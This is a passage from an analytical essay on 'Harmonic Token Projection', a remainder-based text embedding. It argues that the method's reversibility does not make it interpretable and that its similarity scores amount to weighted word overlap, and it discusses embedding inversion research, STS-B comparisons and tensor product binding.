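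The encoding keeps one regularity that a hash like SHA-256 lacks. N is a sum with one term per position, so replacing "c" with "b" at the start of a three-letter word always moves the seven-hour clock back four hours, whatever letters follow. The shift depends on the characters and their positions, not on units of language such as suffixes. With L_max = 5, adding a plural "s" moves the clock forward six hours for "cat" but three for "bird", because the "s" is in a different position. Someone who knows the formula can predict both shifts, but can't tell from either shift alone that a word has become plural.

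Schmitz doesn't always try to give close numbers similar vectors. In his preprint on identification numbers, which has the same date as the one on Harmonic Token Projection, he mixes the digits so that numerically close identifiers don't get similar vectors, and says this enriches the encoding. That makes sense for customer numbers, since 5001 and 5002 may have nothing in common, and Unicode numbers are mostly arbitrary in the same way.

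Ndubuaku and Talhi (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Transformer Embeddings*, found this problem in a formula that really is smooth. They rescale a token's ID, its number in a model's vocabulary, to lie between −1 and 1, then take sines and cosines of it without using remainders. Tokens with neighbouring IDs get very similar vectors, and they point out that "cat" and "cathedral" might be neighbours despite their different meanings. To address this, they add a small trained network that adjusts the formula's output.

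### What question a coordinate answers

Schmitz is right that each coordinate is a defined function of a remainder. But decomposability also requires each coordinate to have a meaning that a person can state and use. A practical way to test this is to ask what somebody learns about a word from one of its coordinates.

In the worked example, a second coordinate of 0.62 means that N leaves a remainder of 1 or 6 on division by 7, since those two hours are at the same height on the clock. The first coordinate, −0.78, rules out 1. About one word in seven will share the remainder 6. For example, "cat" and "cam" both have it, while "car" and "dog" share a remainder of 4 and so have identical first and second coordinates. The remainder doesn't identify any one letter either, because several choices of the third letter will produce it, whatever the first two are. Changing L_max from 3 to 4 also changes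 the remainder for "cat" from 6 to 5.

A few of the package's default moduli do have simpler descriptions because of the choice of base. Since 65,536 is even, N is even for every word shorter than L_max, so the coordinates for modulus 2 are always 0 and 1 for these words. Only some words that fill the whole list get different values. For the moduli 3, 5, 17 and 257, the base leaves a remainder of 1, so the coordinates depend only on the sum of the character codes and not on the order of the letters. The words "listen" and "silent" therefore have the same eight coordinates for these moduli. The sum is a fact about the letters that a person could compute, but it's hard to think of a question about a text that it would answer.

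The definition is even weaker for sentence vectors. Averaging the vectors for "cat" and "dog" with equal weights gives (−0.61, −0.14) for the first pair of coordinates, which is not on the circle. Its direction corresponds to hour 5, but neither word has a remainder of 5.

Coordinates based on remainders can be very informative when the task is about remainders. In *Prime Fourier Embeddings*, Hwang, Bae and Lee (2026) use the same kind of sine and cosine pairs to represent whole numbers, and train small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a chosen prime. They then set the coordinates for one prime at a time to zero. In the tests with ten or more primes, removing the prime that the task used cut accuracy by 82 to 92 percentage points, while removing another prime cut it by only 3 to 9 points on average. This clean separation disappeared when they scrambled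 which coordinates belonged to which prime before training. They tested 35 combinations of settings, but with a single random seed. In this task, "the coordinates for 7" is a useful description because it predicts when those coordinates will matter.

People also care about decimal digits, and an encoding can make those readable. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) describes FoNE, which encodes numbers with sines and cosines that repeat every 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and decodes the output digit by digit. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds related patterns in learned number embeddings, with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in several kinds of language model. It also finds that a simple classifier can't always read the corresponding remainder from the vector, even when the period is strong, so a pattern that fits the decimal system still needs testing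 before anyone relies on it.

A scheme like FoNE's would be possible for text. The remainder when N is divided by 65,536 is the last code in the list, and the remainder when N is divided by 65,536² gives the last two codes together. Coordinates based on these moduli could at least be used to answer questions about spelling, if a computer could store them precisely enough. But the moduli all share factors, so the Chinese Remainder Theorem wouldn't apply to them. Schmitz's recovery method needs coprime moduli, and for any modulus that shares no factor with 65,536, every letter of the word affects the remainder.

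## Whether recovering the text from a vector makes the vector interpretable

Schmitz's claim that anyone can recover the text is true of a single word if the moduli are large enough. But people mostly want to compare sentences, and his decoding formula doesn't cover those. Schmitz makes a sentence vector by taking a weighted average of the word vectors and scaling it to length 1. Each word's weight is 1/log(1 + f), where f is its count in a body of text, so a word that occurs once counts about ten times as much as one that occurs 999 times. He calls the result a "reversible sentence-level embedding". His results table also lists the version without function words as reversible, although he accepts that removing words "discards a small portion of reversible information".

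### What survives the averaging

The average of the vectors for "cat" and "car" can decode to a different string, "cas". On the seven-hour clock from the worked example, "cat" is at hour 6 and "car" is at hour 4, so their average points to hour 5. On the other two clocks it points to hours 9 and 10. All three hours are the correct remainders for "cas", so the decoder would return "cas" with L_max = 3, equal weights and enough moduli of 5 or more to identify any three-letter string. Most pairs of words have numbers much further apart, and their average usually decodes to unrelated characters or to a number too large to represent a word.

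Dividing by the length does no harm here, since it doesn't change the angle of any pair of coordinates. Averaging, however, discards word order, so no decoder can tell whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog. It also discards the number of repetitions, so "good good bad bad" has the same average as "good bad". The version without function words may also lose "not", which many lists of function words include.

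Schmitz could preserve word order, and so make exact recovery possible, by treating a whole sentence as one long token. With 512 coordinates and the package's default moduli, this would work for sentences of up to 143 characters. But he would probably lose the similarity scores, because adding one word near the start would change nearly every coordinate, and having most of their words in common would no longer give two sentences similar vectors.

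Someone with a list of likely words can still recover a good deal from an average. Summers-Stay, Sutor and Li (2018), in *Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors*, treat the task as a system of equations. They look for weights x₁, x₂, … that satisfy

v = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x_Nd_N

where d₁ to d_N are the vectors of all the words in a dictionary. A dictionary usually has far more words than the vectors have coordinates, so infinitely many sets of weights fit. They look for a set in which nearly all the weights are zero, because a short text uses few of the dictionary's words. With learned vectors of 300 coordinates and a dictionary of 100,000 words, picking the words nearest to the average recovered only 2 words, while their search recovered 36 along with their weights. A single vector of 600 coordinates was enough to recover all 90 fruits on a Wikipedia list.

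Nobody appears to have tried this on Harmonic Token Projection, but it seems feasible for a ten-word sentence at 512 coordinates. The search would return the words and their weights but not their order, and it would miss any name or misspelling not in the dictionary. Needing a dictionary to read the vectors is awkward for a method that Schmitz advertises as needing no vocabulary.

Learned word vectors allow the same kind of search, although Schmitz's table marks word2vec and GloVe as not reversible. According to *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs*, combinations of word vectors essentially preserve the counts of words and short word sequences in a text. In *On the Compressed Sensing Properties of Word Embeddings*, Khodak (2018) found that learned vectors are more efficient than random ones for recovering a text's words from such a combination.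 So for sentences, Schmitz's averages are not obviously more reversible than averages of word2vec vectors.

### What it means for a language model to be invertible

Decoder-only transformers, the kind of network behind most chatbots, compute each token's vector from that token and the ones before it. The last token's vector therefore depends on the whole text, and some embedding models use it to represent the text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts have different last-token vectors, except with probability zero. A function that always gives different outputs for different inputs is called injective.

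The proof starts with two prompts, s and s′, and the squared distance between their vectors:

h(θ) = |r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)|²

Here θ stands for all the model's parameters and r is the last-token vector. The two prompts' vectors collide when h is 0. The network is built from real-analytic functions, which are very smooth, so h is either 0 for every θ or 0 only on a set of θ with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one θ that separates the two prompts, so h is not 0 for every θ. Random starting parameters therefore miss the set where h is 0 with probability one, and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, doesn't move them onto it.

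The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum text length, starting parameters drawn from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of training steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Someone could still build a model by hand that gives different texts the same vector, for instance by giving two words identical initial vectors. The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. A last-token vector from Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates, or 131,072 bits if each takes 32. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so there are more possible texts of 8,000 tokens than possible vectors. Some of those texts must therefore share a vector, though nearly all of them would be gibberish.

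For ordinary text, the tests support the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other sources, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. In a harder test on two models, they took the 10 prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and compared over 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. They also found none after rounding the parameters of several models to 4 or 8 bits, which the theorem doesn't cover.

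Nikolaou and colleagues also provide an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt one token at a time. It tries candidates for the first token until the model produces the observed vector, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. For T tokens and a vocabulary of V, this takes at most T × V trials. On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, in 28 seconds on average. But it requires the vector at every position, and a text embedding is one vector. They think exact recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but leave an efficient method to future work.

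In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) argues that transformers are not invertible in the strict sense, which requires a one-to-one match between all possible inputs and all possible outputs. Parts of a transformer, such as layer normalization, break this rule. Layer normalization subtracts the average from a vector's coordinates, so (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) give the same output. This is consistent with the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, who accept that the components can merge different vectors but prove that the vectors of actual prompts almost surely stay distinct. Badger agrees that language models are almost guaranteed to be invertible if the inputs come from a finite set of texts.

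Badger prefers a practical definition, under which a model is invertible only if somebody can find the inverse with a feasible amount of computing, which he sets at about 24 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. To test this, he trained a second network to reconstruct 512-token texts from a single vector. It got between 5% and 6% of the tokens right for versions of BERT, Llama and Qwen, barely more than the 4.67% it got for a smaller, untrained network. With 16-token texts, it got 35% to 40% right. These figures are lower limits, since a better decoder might recover more. Networks that Badger trained specifically to reproduce their input could store much more, and the decoder recovered 77% of 512 tokens from the best of them.

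By Badger's practical standard, Schmitz's word vectors are clearly more invertible than a language model's text vectors, because decoding them takes a little arithmetic and no training. Easy decoding is useful for a freight database that has to return the exact label, but it doesn't give any coordinate a meaning.

### Reconstructing text from sentence embeddings

Researchers have studied inversion mainly as a privacy problem, because companies often store the vectors of private documents in databases run by somebody else. In 2020, Song and Raghunathan recovered 50–70% of a sentence's words, according to *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026). In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues recovered whole texts with their words in order. In their method, Vec2Text, one network generates a text from the vector. The attacker embeds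 that text, and a second network revises it to bring its vector closer to the original.

The first guesses never matched the original text exactly. After 50 rounds of revision, with a search over several candidates in each round, the method recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly. For an OpenAI embedding model, the share of texts recovered fell with length, from 61% at about 32 tokens to 8% at about 81 tokens. A replication in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) got similar results after one round of revision, with word-overlap scores of 49.4 on one dataset and 40.8 on another, compared with 50.7 and 44.1 in the original study.

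Later attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two. ALGEN uses a few leaked vectors to learn a linear map from the target model's vectors to the attacker's own. Zero2Text needs no leaked vectors paired with their texts. Instead, a language model proposes sentences, and the attacker selects those whose estimated vectors best match the target vector.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text on two commercial models and one older open model, then tested it on texts of 60–80 characters with at most five rounds of revision. Exact matches, ignoring capitalization, ranged from 6% for code snippets with the older model to 47.4% for health-related prompts with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. They didn't test how well Vec2Text predicts the text without the embedding, so some of the success may come from stock phrases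 it has learned, such as "What are the symptoms of".

Elaasar and Lopes treat these results as a reason to restrict access to stored vectors, and it would be odd to treat them as evidence that text-embedding-3-small is interpretable. The attack recovers a text but doesn't show what any coordinate measures. The same is true of decoding with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The lawyer whose search left out a tenancy dispute could already read that case, so recovering its text from the vector would give her nothing new. She still wouldn't know why it ranked below 20 others.

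Morris and colleagues also found that adding a little random noise to the vectors cut the reconstruction score to 13% of its original value, while search quality fell by only about 2%. So the usefulness of these vectors for comparing texts doesn't depend on being able to recover the exact words.

### Equal information in readable and unreadable codes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, offer an argument that explains why reversibility is such a weak test. Let S be a text and T some property of it, such as whether it is a complaint. The mutual information between T and a representation R is

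I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader who knows R. Processing can't increase mutual information, so neither encoding a text nor decoding it again can add any. If e is the encoding and decoding returns the original text exactly, then

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; e(S)) ≥ I(T; e⁻¹(e(S))) = I(T; S)

The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal. A reversible encoding therefore has the same mutual information with any property as the text does. Pimentel and colleagues apply this to BERT by assuming that no two of its contextual vectors are identical, which they consider a mild assumption. The later proof by Nikolaou and colleagues supports a similar assumption for decoder-only models, which do not include BERT.

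Suppose a delivery company receives only four messages, all equally likely, and gives each a code of two digits:

| Message | Type | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel is late | complaint | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The box is broken | complaint | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| The driver was kind | praise | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| It came early | praise | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Both codes identify the message exactly, and both have 1 bit of mutual information with its type. In code A, the first digit is 0 for complaints and 1 for praise, so anyone can learn what it means. In code B, each digit on its own leaves the odds of complaint or praise at 50–50, so the reader has to check whether the two digits are equal. Somebody who knew only that both codes were reversible couldn't tell which had a readable digit.

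Schmitz's word vectors and the table of random numbers also have as much mutual information with any property of a word as the word's spelling does. His sentence vectors, which are averages of word vectors, can have less than the sentence's text. If "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are equally likely, the text has 1 bit of information about who bit whom, and the average has none. Codes A and B differ in how much work a reader has to do to get the answer. Pimentel and colleagues call this ease of extraction but don't define it.

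Being able to recover a word from its vector with a decoder does not show that the vector itself is interpretable, because encrypted text can also be recovered exactly with a key. A doctor who has the key to an encrypted medical record finds the diagnosis by decrypting the file and reading the record, not by examining individual bytes of the encrypted file.

A vector can be readable even if the text can't be recovered from it. For example, a vector could record whether a sentence mentions a person, whether it mentions food, and whether it is in the past tense. "A man is eating food" becomes (yes, yes, no), which anyone who knows the three questions can read. "A woman is cooking soup" has the same answers, so nobody could recover either sentence from the vector.

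## What a similarity score between analytic vectors measures

Schmitz's remaining premise is that similarity scores between his vectors track human judgement. His formula is explicit, so anyone can work out on paper what the scores depend on, which is rarely possible with a trained model.

### The cosine of two words

A word's vector has a sine and a cosine for each modulus. The squares of the two always add up to 1, so a vector with k moduli has length √k. If two words sit at angles a and b on the same clock, that clock adds sin a sin b + cos a cos b to the sum of products, which equals cos(a − b). For two words with the numbers N and N′, the cosine similarity is therefore

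cos(E, E′) = (1/k) × [cos(2π(N − N′)/m₁) + … + cos(2π(N − N′)/m_k)]

The similarity score between two words' vectors is an average over all the clocks. A clock contributes 1 if the two words are at the same hour and about −1 if they are on opposite sides.

With the moduli 7, 11 and 13 from the earlier example, "cat" is two hours ahead of "car" on every clock. The three cosines are −0.22, 0.42 and 0.57, which average 0.25. Setting L_max to 4 instead of 3 changes every nonzero gap.

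| Pair | L_max = 3 | L_max = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| cat, car | 0.25 | −0.84 |
| cat, dog | 0.00 | −0.31 |
| car, dog | 0.77 | 0.16 |

With L_max = 3, "cat" is more similar to "car" than to "dog". Raising L_max to 4 changes only the amount of padding, but it makes "cat" more similar to "dog" than to "car".

The formula depends only on N − N′. Adding an "s" in fourth place always changes N by the same amount, so "cat" and "cats" have exactly the same similarity as "dog" and "dogs". "New" and "news" also have this similarity, even though "news" is not the plural of "new".

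With many moduli, nearly all these similarities should be close to zero. Suppose the gap between two different words is equally likely to be any number of hours on each clock, and that the clocks are independent. The average of cos(2πd/m) over all m possible gaps d is then 0, and for any modulus above 2 the average of its square is 1/2. The average over k clocks has mean 0 and standard deviation

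1/√(2k)

For 512 coordinates, k is 256 and the standard deviation is about 0.04. Most pairs of different words would score between −0.09 and 0.09, while every word scores 1 with itself.

The assumption is exactly true if N is a random number below the product of the moduli, because the Chinese Remainder Theorem then makes every combination of remainders equally likely. Real words are not random numbers, but their remainders should usually be about as unrelated as random ones because N is much larger than the package's primes. The choice of base creates some exceptions. A modulus that is a power of two, up to 65,536, adds 1 for every pair of words shorter than L_max, and anagrams have the same remainders for the moduli 3, 5, 17 and 257. With the package's 256 primes, these exceptions add about 0.02 to the similarity of "listen" and "silent", which is less than the noise.

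The assumption fails badly if a modulus is very large. With a modulus near 65,536^L_max, the clock has room for every possible string of Unicode characters, and words in lowercase English letters occupy only a small part of it. Their angles lie within about 0.0024 radians of each other, so any two of them have a cosine above 0.99999, regardless of what they mean.

### Why sentence similarity becomes word overlap

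A sentence vector is a weighted average of word vectors, so the similarity of two sentences expands into one term for every pair of words, one from each sentence. The terms for identical words are large and the rest are close to zero. If word t occurs n(t) times in a sentence and has weight w(t), let x(t) = w(t) × n(t), with x′(t) for the other sentence. Leaving out the terms close to zero gives

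cos(S, S′) ≈ Σ x(t)x′(t) / (√Σx(t)² × √Σx′(t)²)

The right-hand side is the cosine between two lists of weighted word counts, a measure that search engines used long before neural networks. Spelling is used only to decide whether two words are the same.

The small terms don't build up in longer sentences. Two ten-word sentences with nothing in common have 100 of them, but they partly cancel. Dividing by the lengths of the sentence vectors then brings the standard deviation back to about 0.04.

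If no word repeats within either sentence and all weights are equal, the formula reduces to the number of shared words divided by √(n × n′), where n and n′ are the sentence lengths. Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Settle for Average, Go for the Max*, call this measure Otsuka and list it among the standard measures of set overlap. They illustrate its weakness with "he has a cat" and "she had one dog", which score 0 although both are about owning a pet.

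Two similarity scores in Schmitz's software documentation can be compared with the approximation. "A man is playing a guitar" and "a person plays the guitar" score about 0.44. With equal weights, their word-count cosine is 3/√40 = 0.47, from the shared words "a" and "guitar". "A man is playing a guitar" and "the stock market fell" share no words and score about −0.03. Both scores are within one standard deviation of what overlap predicts. In the first pair, "playing" and "plays" do not raise the score, although they are forms of the same verb. By default, the package also keeps capital letters, so it treats "Guitar" and "guitar" as unrelated words.

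Consider a paraphrase with no shared words:

- Doctors treat infants
- Physicians care for babies

The predicted score is 0, give or take 0.04, for both "Doctors treat infants" and "prices fell on Monday", so which of the two pairs ranks higher is random. A person would rate the paraphrase near the top of the STS-B scale and the other pair at the bottom.

A pair with opposite meanings can do much better:

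- The drug is safe for children
- The drug is not safe for children

These sentences share six words, and with equal weights they score about 6/√42 = 0.93. If the software first removes function words, using a list that includes "not", the two sentences become identical and score 1. People might give this pair a middling rating because both sentences are about the same drug and patients, but they wouldn't say the two mean the same thing.

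To give partial credit for "doctors" and "physicians", a method needs information that the words are related, which their letters don't provide. Zhelezniak and colleagues get this information from word vectors trained on large amounts of text. It could also come from a dictionary of synonyms, but Schmitz's formula uses neither source.

### The weights need data

Plain overlap counts shared function words (stopwords) as much as any other shared words. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2024), in *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, cite a count showing that the 13 most frequent tokens made up 30% of a news collection. Schmitz therefore drops function words or gives frequent words small weights.

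His own weight, 1/log(1 + f) for a word with count f, enters the score once for each sentence, so a shared word counts in proportion to the square of its weight. A shared word with f = 1 therefore adds about 99 times as much to the numerator as one with f = 999. For a word that never occurs in the reference text, f and log(1 + f) are both 0, so the printed formula divides by zero, which is a problem for a method meant to work on any string. Smooth inverse frequency, another scheme that Stankevičius and Lukoševičius describe, avoids this by using the weight a/(a + p), where p is the word's share of the text and a is a constant. An unseen word then gets the maximum weight of 1.

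For most of his reported scores, Schmitz uses a standard scheme called TF-IDF, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency. It multiplies a word's count in the sentence by log(n/d), where n is the number of documents in a collection and d is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 documents, the count is multiplied by 4.6 for a word found in 10 of them and by 0.11 for a word found in 900.

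Any of these weights makes the sentence vectors depend on data. The frequency of "guitar" is a fact about how people use English and can't be computed from the word's letters. A stopword list likewise depends on someone's knowledge of the language. Schmitz says his weighting keeps "corpus independence", but he defines f as the word's frequency in a corpus. In the later conference paper, Schmitz and his co-authors call this a reference corpus. Gomes and colleagues say they obtained their STS-B result without corpus statistics, but their correlation of 0.68 matches the TF-IDF result in Schmitz's preprint.

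### What the reported scores suggest

On the 1,379 English test pairs, with 512 coordinates, Schmitz reports a Spearman correlation of 0.694 with stopwords removed and 0.678 with TF-IDF. He rounds the first figure to 0.70 in his main comparison. In a separate test on ten languages, also with TF-IDF, the average is 0.64. English and Italian score highest, at 0.668, and Chinese scores lowest, at 0.553. He doesn't explain why English gets 0.668 in this test and 0.678 in the other.

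Schmitz sees the results across languages as evidence that the encoding is language-agnostic. Word overlap is also language-agnostic, as long as word boundaries can be identified. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so it needed a separate program to find them. The pairs in the other nine languages were machine-translated from English, and two sentences that share words in English will often share words in translation.

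A more informative result comes from varying the number of coordinates. For D coordinates, the noise from unrelated words should have a standard deviation of about 1/√D. If a method's score is a fixed signal plus independent noise that shrinks in this way, its correlation with human ratings should rise quickly at first and then level off, following a curve of the form

correlation = A / √(1 + c/D)

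where A is the correlation the method would reach without noise. Setting A to 0.682 and c to 5.4 gives the last column below.

| Coordinates | Expected noise | Schmitz's reported correlation | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.444 | 0.445 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.531 | 0.527 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.584 | 0.590 |
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.636 | 0.631 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 0.654 | 0.655 |
| 128 | 0.09 | 0.672 | 0.668 |
| 256 | 0.06 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
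| 512 | 0.04 | 0.678 | 0.678 |
| 1,024 | 0.03 | 0.681 | 0.680 |

The curve is within 0.006 of all nine results, which is a good fit for two adjustable parameters. But the model is a simplification. The fitted c implies that the underlying scores vary more from pair to pair than overlap scores probably do, perhaps because sentences with many words in common have less noise than the model assumes. Any fixed signal plus shrinking noise would also produce a similar curve, so the evidence that the signal is overlap comes from the derivation.

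Schmitz interprets the same figures as a sign that the harmonic basis captures meaning efficiently even with few coordinates. The result for 4 coordinates makes this hard to believe. If he used the package's default moduli, 2 and 3, the encoding would sort all words shorter than L_max into only three groups, by the sum of their letter codes. Those groups seem unrelated to meaning, yet the correlation is already 0.44. Word overlap easily explains the correlation, because a word that occurs in both sentences always falls into the same group.

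### Is it really as good as BERT?

Schmitz says that his method slightly surpasses BERT, with 0.70 against 0.68. *LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025), a paper about a different interpretable embedding, gives STS-B scores for many of the same methods, and some are very different from Schmitz's.

| Method | Schmitz | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Plain word counts | not listed | 0.55 |
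| word2vec | 0.61 | not listed |
| GloVe | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Harmonic Token Projection, TF-IDF | 0.68 | not listed |
| Harmonic Token Projection, no stopwords | 0.70 | not listed |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.77 | 0.79 and 0.83 |
| AnglE | not listed | 0.89 |

The two Sentence-BERT scores in the last column are for an older and a newer version. AnglE, a sentence encoder built on a large pretrained model, has the highest score in Wang and colleagues' May 2025 comparison.

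The disagreement about BERT is too large to come from rounding or small differences in software. Wang and colleagues' 0.46 matches the figure Reimers and Gurevych published for a plain average of BERT's output vectors. Devlin and colleagues, who created BERT, reported about 0.86 for the base model, but that was after training it further on STS-B. Schmitz's 0.68 matches neither figure. Gomes and colleagues don't name their exact source for the 0.68 or say how it pooled the token vectors.

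Extracting the vectors differently can give a score near 0.68. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius put each sentence into a template such as "This sentence: … means", followed by a blank for BERT to fill in, and used the vector at the blank as the sentence embedding. Changing only the template raised the average score over eight similarity tasks from 63.4 to 70.4 on a scale of 100. Because these are averages, we can't use them to identify the source of Schmitz's figure, but they show that "BERT's score" means very little unless we know how the sentence vector was made.

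Untuned BERT is also a weak baseline to match. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, plain word counts beat it by 0.08 on STS-B. *Word Rotator's Distance* (2020) had already noted that BERT and its variants had not done well at judging sentence similarity without supervised training. Schmitz says he gets about 90% of Sentence-BERT's correlation. The figure would be 84% against the newer version of Sentence-BERT in Wang and colleagues' list, and 79% against AnglE.

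Harmonic Token Projection scores 0.68 or more while plain word counts score 0.55, which is hard to explain if it only measures overlap. The gap is probably due to preprocessing. For the word counts, Wang and colleagues use BERT's vocabulary of 28,996 words and word pieces and apply no rarity weights, so "the" counts as much as "guitar". Schmitz either drops such common words or gives them small weights. In *Sentence Pair Scoring*, Baudiš, Pichl and colleagues (2016) describe weighted overlap, including TF-IDF, as a strong baseline for many tasks that compare two sentences, but they don't test it on STS-B, which didn't exist yet. An STS-B score for word counts with Schmitz's exact weights or stopword list would settle whether preprocessing explains the gap, but nobody seems to have published one, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

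### Replacing the formula with random numbers

A fairly easy experiment could show whether the harmonic codes contribute anything. It would replace the 256 angles that Schmitz's pipeline computes from each word's remainders with angles drawn at random, once for each distinct word. The sentence pairs, the rules for splitting them into words, the stopword list or weights, and the cosine would stay the same. Seeding the random generator with the word itself would always give the same word the same angles, so the random version would be just as deterministic as the original.

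If the overlap explanation is right, random codes should do about as well as harmonic ones, around 0.68 with TF-IDF and 0.69 with stopwords removed. An exact word-count cosine with the same weights should do as well or very slightly better, because it has no noise. This second prediction is riskier. If exact counts with Schmitz's weights stayed near 0.55, that would be strong evidence against the overlap explanation. If harmonic codes consistently beat random ones, that would support his claim that the geometry of written symbols carries some meaning.

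One set of random codes would not be enough. Drawing 16 or more sets would show how much of any difference is due to chance. Baudiš and colleagues, who worked with trained networks, averaged 16 runs with different random seeds because on one dataset the variation between runs was more than twice the usual gap between successive record-setting papers. The choice of test pairs also adds uncertainty. With 1,379 pairs, a correlation near 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.015, so even the reported lead of 0.02 over BERT is weak evidence of a real difference. Zhelezniak and colleagues complain that most papers on sentence similarity estimate this uncertainty badly or not at all. They recommend resampling the test pairs many times and calculating the difference between two methods each time.

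Two variations would make the test more informative. One is to shuffle the harmonic vectors among the words, so that "cat" might get the vector for "treaty". This keeps the formula's vectors and breaks only their connection with spelling. The other is to score only the pairs that share no words after preprocessing. Overlap is zero for all of them, so any correlation with human ratings would have to come from the codes. This is probably the fairest test of Schmitz's claim, though STS-B may have too few such pairs for a precise answer.

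Stankevičius and Lukoševičius ran an experiment close to the main one, though they weren't testing Schmitz's method. They gave every token in BERT's vocabulary a random vector of 768 coordinates and averaged these to get sentence vectors. They then tried improvements such as weighting tokens by rarity, dropping the most frequent ones and rescaling the sentence vectors. With the best of these, random vectors scored almost as well as BERT-derived ones on similarity tasks. Their improvements go beyond anything Schmitz did, and they tested eight similarity datasets rather than only STS-B, so the result doesn't predict his score. But it shows that token vectors can get competitive scores without containing any information about meaning or even spelling.

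I would guess that the random codes would match the harmonic ones, and I'd be surprised by a difference of more than 0.01 or 0.02. Schmitz's premise would still be true as he states it, since the scores do track human judgement to some extent. But his explanation, that meaning emerges from the structure of the symbols, would fail. Schmitz and his co-authors come close to conceding this when they write that the model "captures form rather than use".

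### An overlap score is easy to explain

A defender could accept all of this and argue that it supports interpretability. If the score is essentially weighted word overlap, a user can understand it. The guitar sentences scored 0.44 because they share "a" and "guitar", and the paraphrase about doctors scored near zero because it shares no words. Few people could explain a Sentence-BERT score this way. The lawyer whose search missed a tenancy dispute could be told that the case said "lessee" where she had typed "tenant", and she could search again with "lessee".

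The score is more interpretable than the coordinates for this reason, but the explanation comes from the words, and the harmonic vectors only make it harder to find. A person given only two sentence vectors can't see which words the sentences share. She has to go back to the texts or search for likely words, as described earlier. A list of word counts directly shows the shared words and their contributions, which add up exactly to the score.

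Harmonic codes also add noise that word counts don't have. An error of 0.04 hardly affects a correlation over 1,379 pairs, but it matters more in a search. Among a million records that share no words with a query, the highest score would be about 0.2 by chance. That record could rank above one with a small overlap, and the only explanation would be that some remainders happened to be close.

The analytic vectors have a fixed length of 512 numbers and need no stored vocabulary, whereas the word counts in Wang and colleagues' comparison need 28,996 numbers. This is a practical advantage for a database, but seeded random codes have it too, so it doesn't depend on sines, cosines or remainders.

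## Encodings whose parts have names: word counts, role binding, questions and anchor texts

Schmitz starts with a formula and then looks for meaning in its output, whereas other designers start with something a reader might want to know, such as which words a text contains or who did what to whom, and build the vector so that part of it records the answer. These encodings are arguably the most decomposable, because each part has a description in ordinary language. But some use a learned model to fill in the values, so the descriptions can be wrong.

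### One coordinate per word

The bag of words, a list of word counts, is the oldest of these encodings. Each word in a fixed vocabulary has its own coordinate, so each term in the sum of products used to compute cosine similarity corresponds to one word. That term is zero unless both texts contain the word.

The word-count vectors for "the tenant broke the lease" and "the landlord broke the lease" have a dot product of 6. The word "the" adds 2 × 2 = 4, and "broke" and "lease" add 1 each. Both vectors have length √7, so the cosine is 6/7, or 0.86, with 0.57 coming from "the" and 0.14 from each of the other two shared words. A reader can see that two thirds of the score comes from a word with no bearing on the dispute, and can fix the problem by dropping that word.

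Paraphrases are a problem, as they are for Schmitz's scores. "The lessee broke the lease" also scores 0.86 against the sentence about the tenant, although a lessee is a tenant and a landlord is the opposing party. The coordinate names are also less informative than they may seem. A 1 for "bank" means that the word occurs, not that the text is about money, and a 1 for "not" doesn't show what the text denies.

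### Who did what to whom

Word counts also lose the difference between "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way to keep it, which he called tensor product binding. Each word (the filler) has a vector, and so does each role it can play, such as agent or patient (the one acted on). To bind a filler f to a role r, multiply every number in f by every number in r, which gives a grid written f ⊗ r. The code for the sentence is the sum of the grids:

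T = dog ⊗ agent + bites ⊗ action + man ⊗ patient

For a small example, let the word vectors be dog = (3, 0), bites = (3, 3) and man = (0, 3), and let the role vectors be agent = (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), action = (2/3, 1/3, −2/3) and patient = (2/3, −2/3, 1/3). The role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

| Product | Top row of grid | Bottom row of grid |
|---|---|---|
| dog ⊗ agent | 1, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
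| bites ⊗ action | 2, 1, −2 | 2, 1, −2 |
| man ⊗ patient | 0, 0, 0 | 2, −2, 1 |
| Sum | 3, 3, 0 | 4, −1, −1 |

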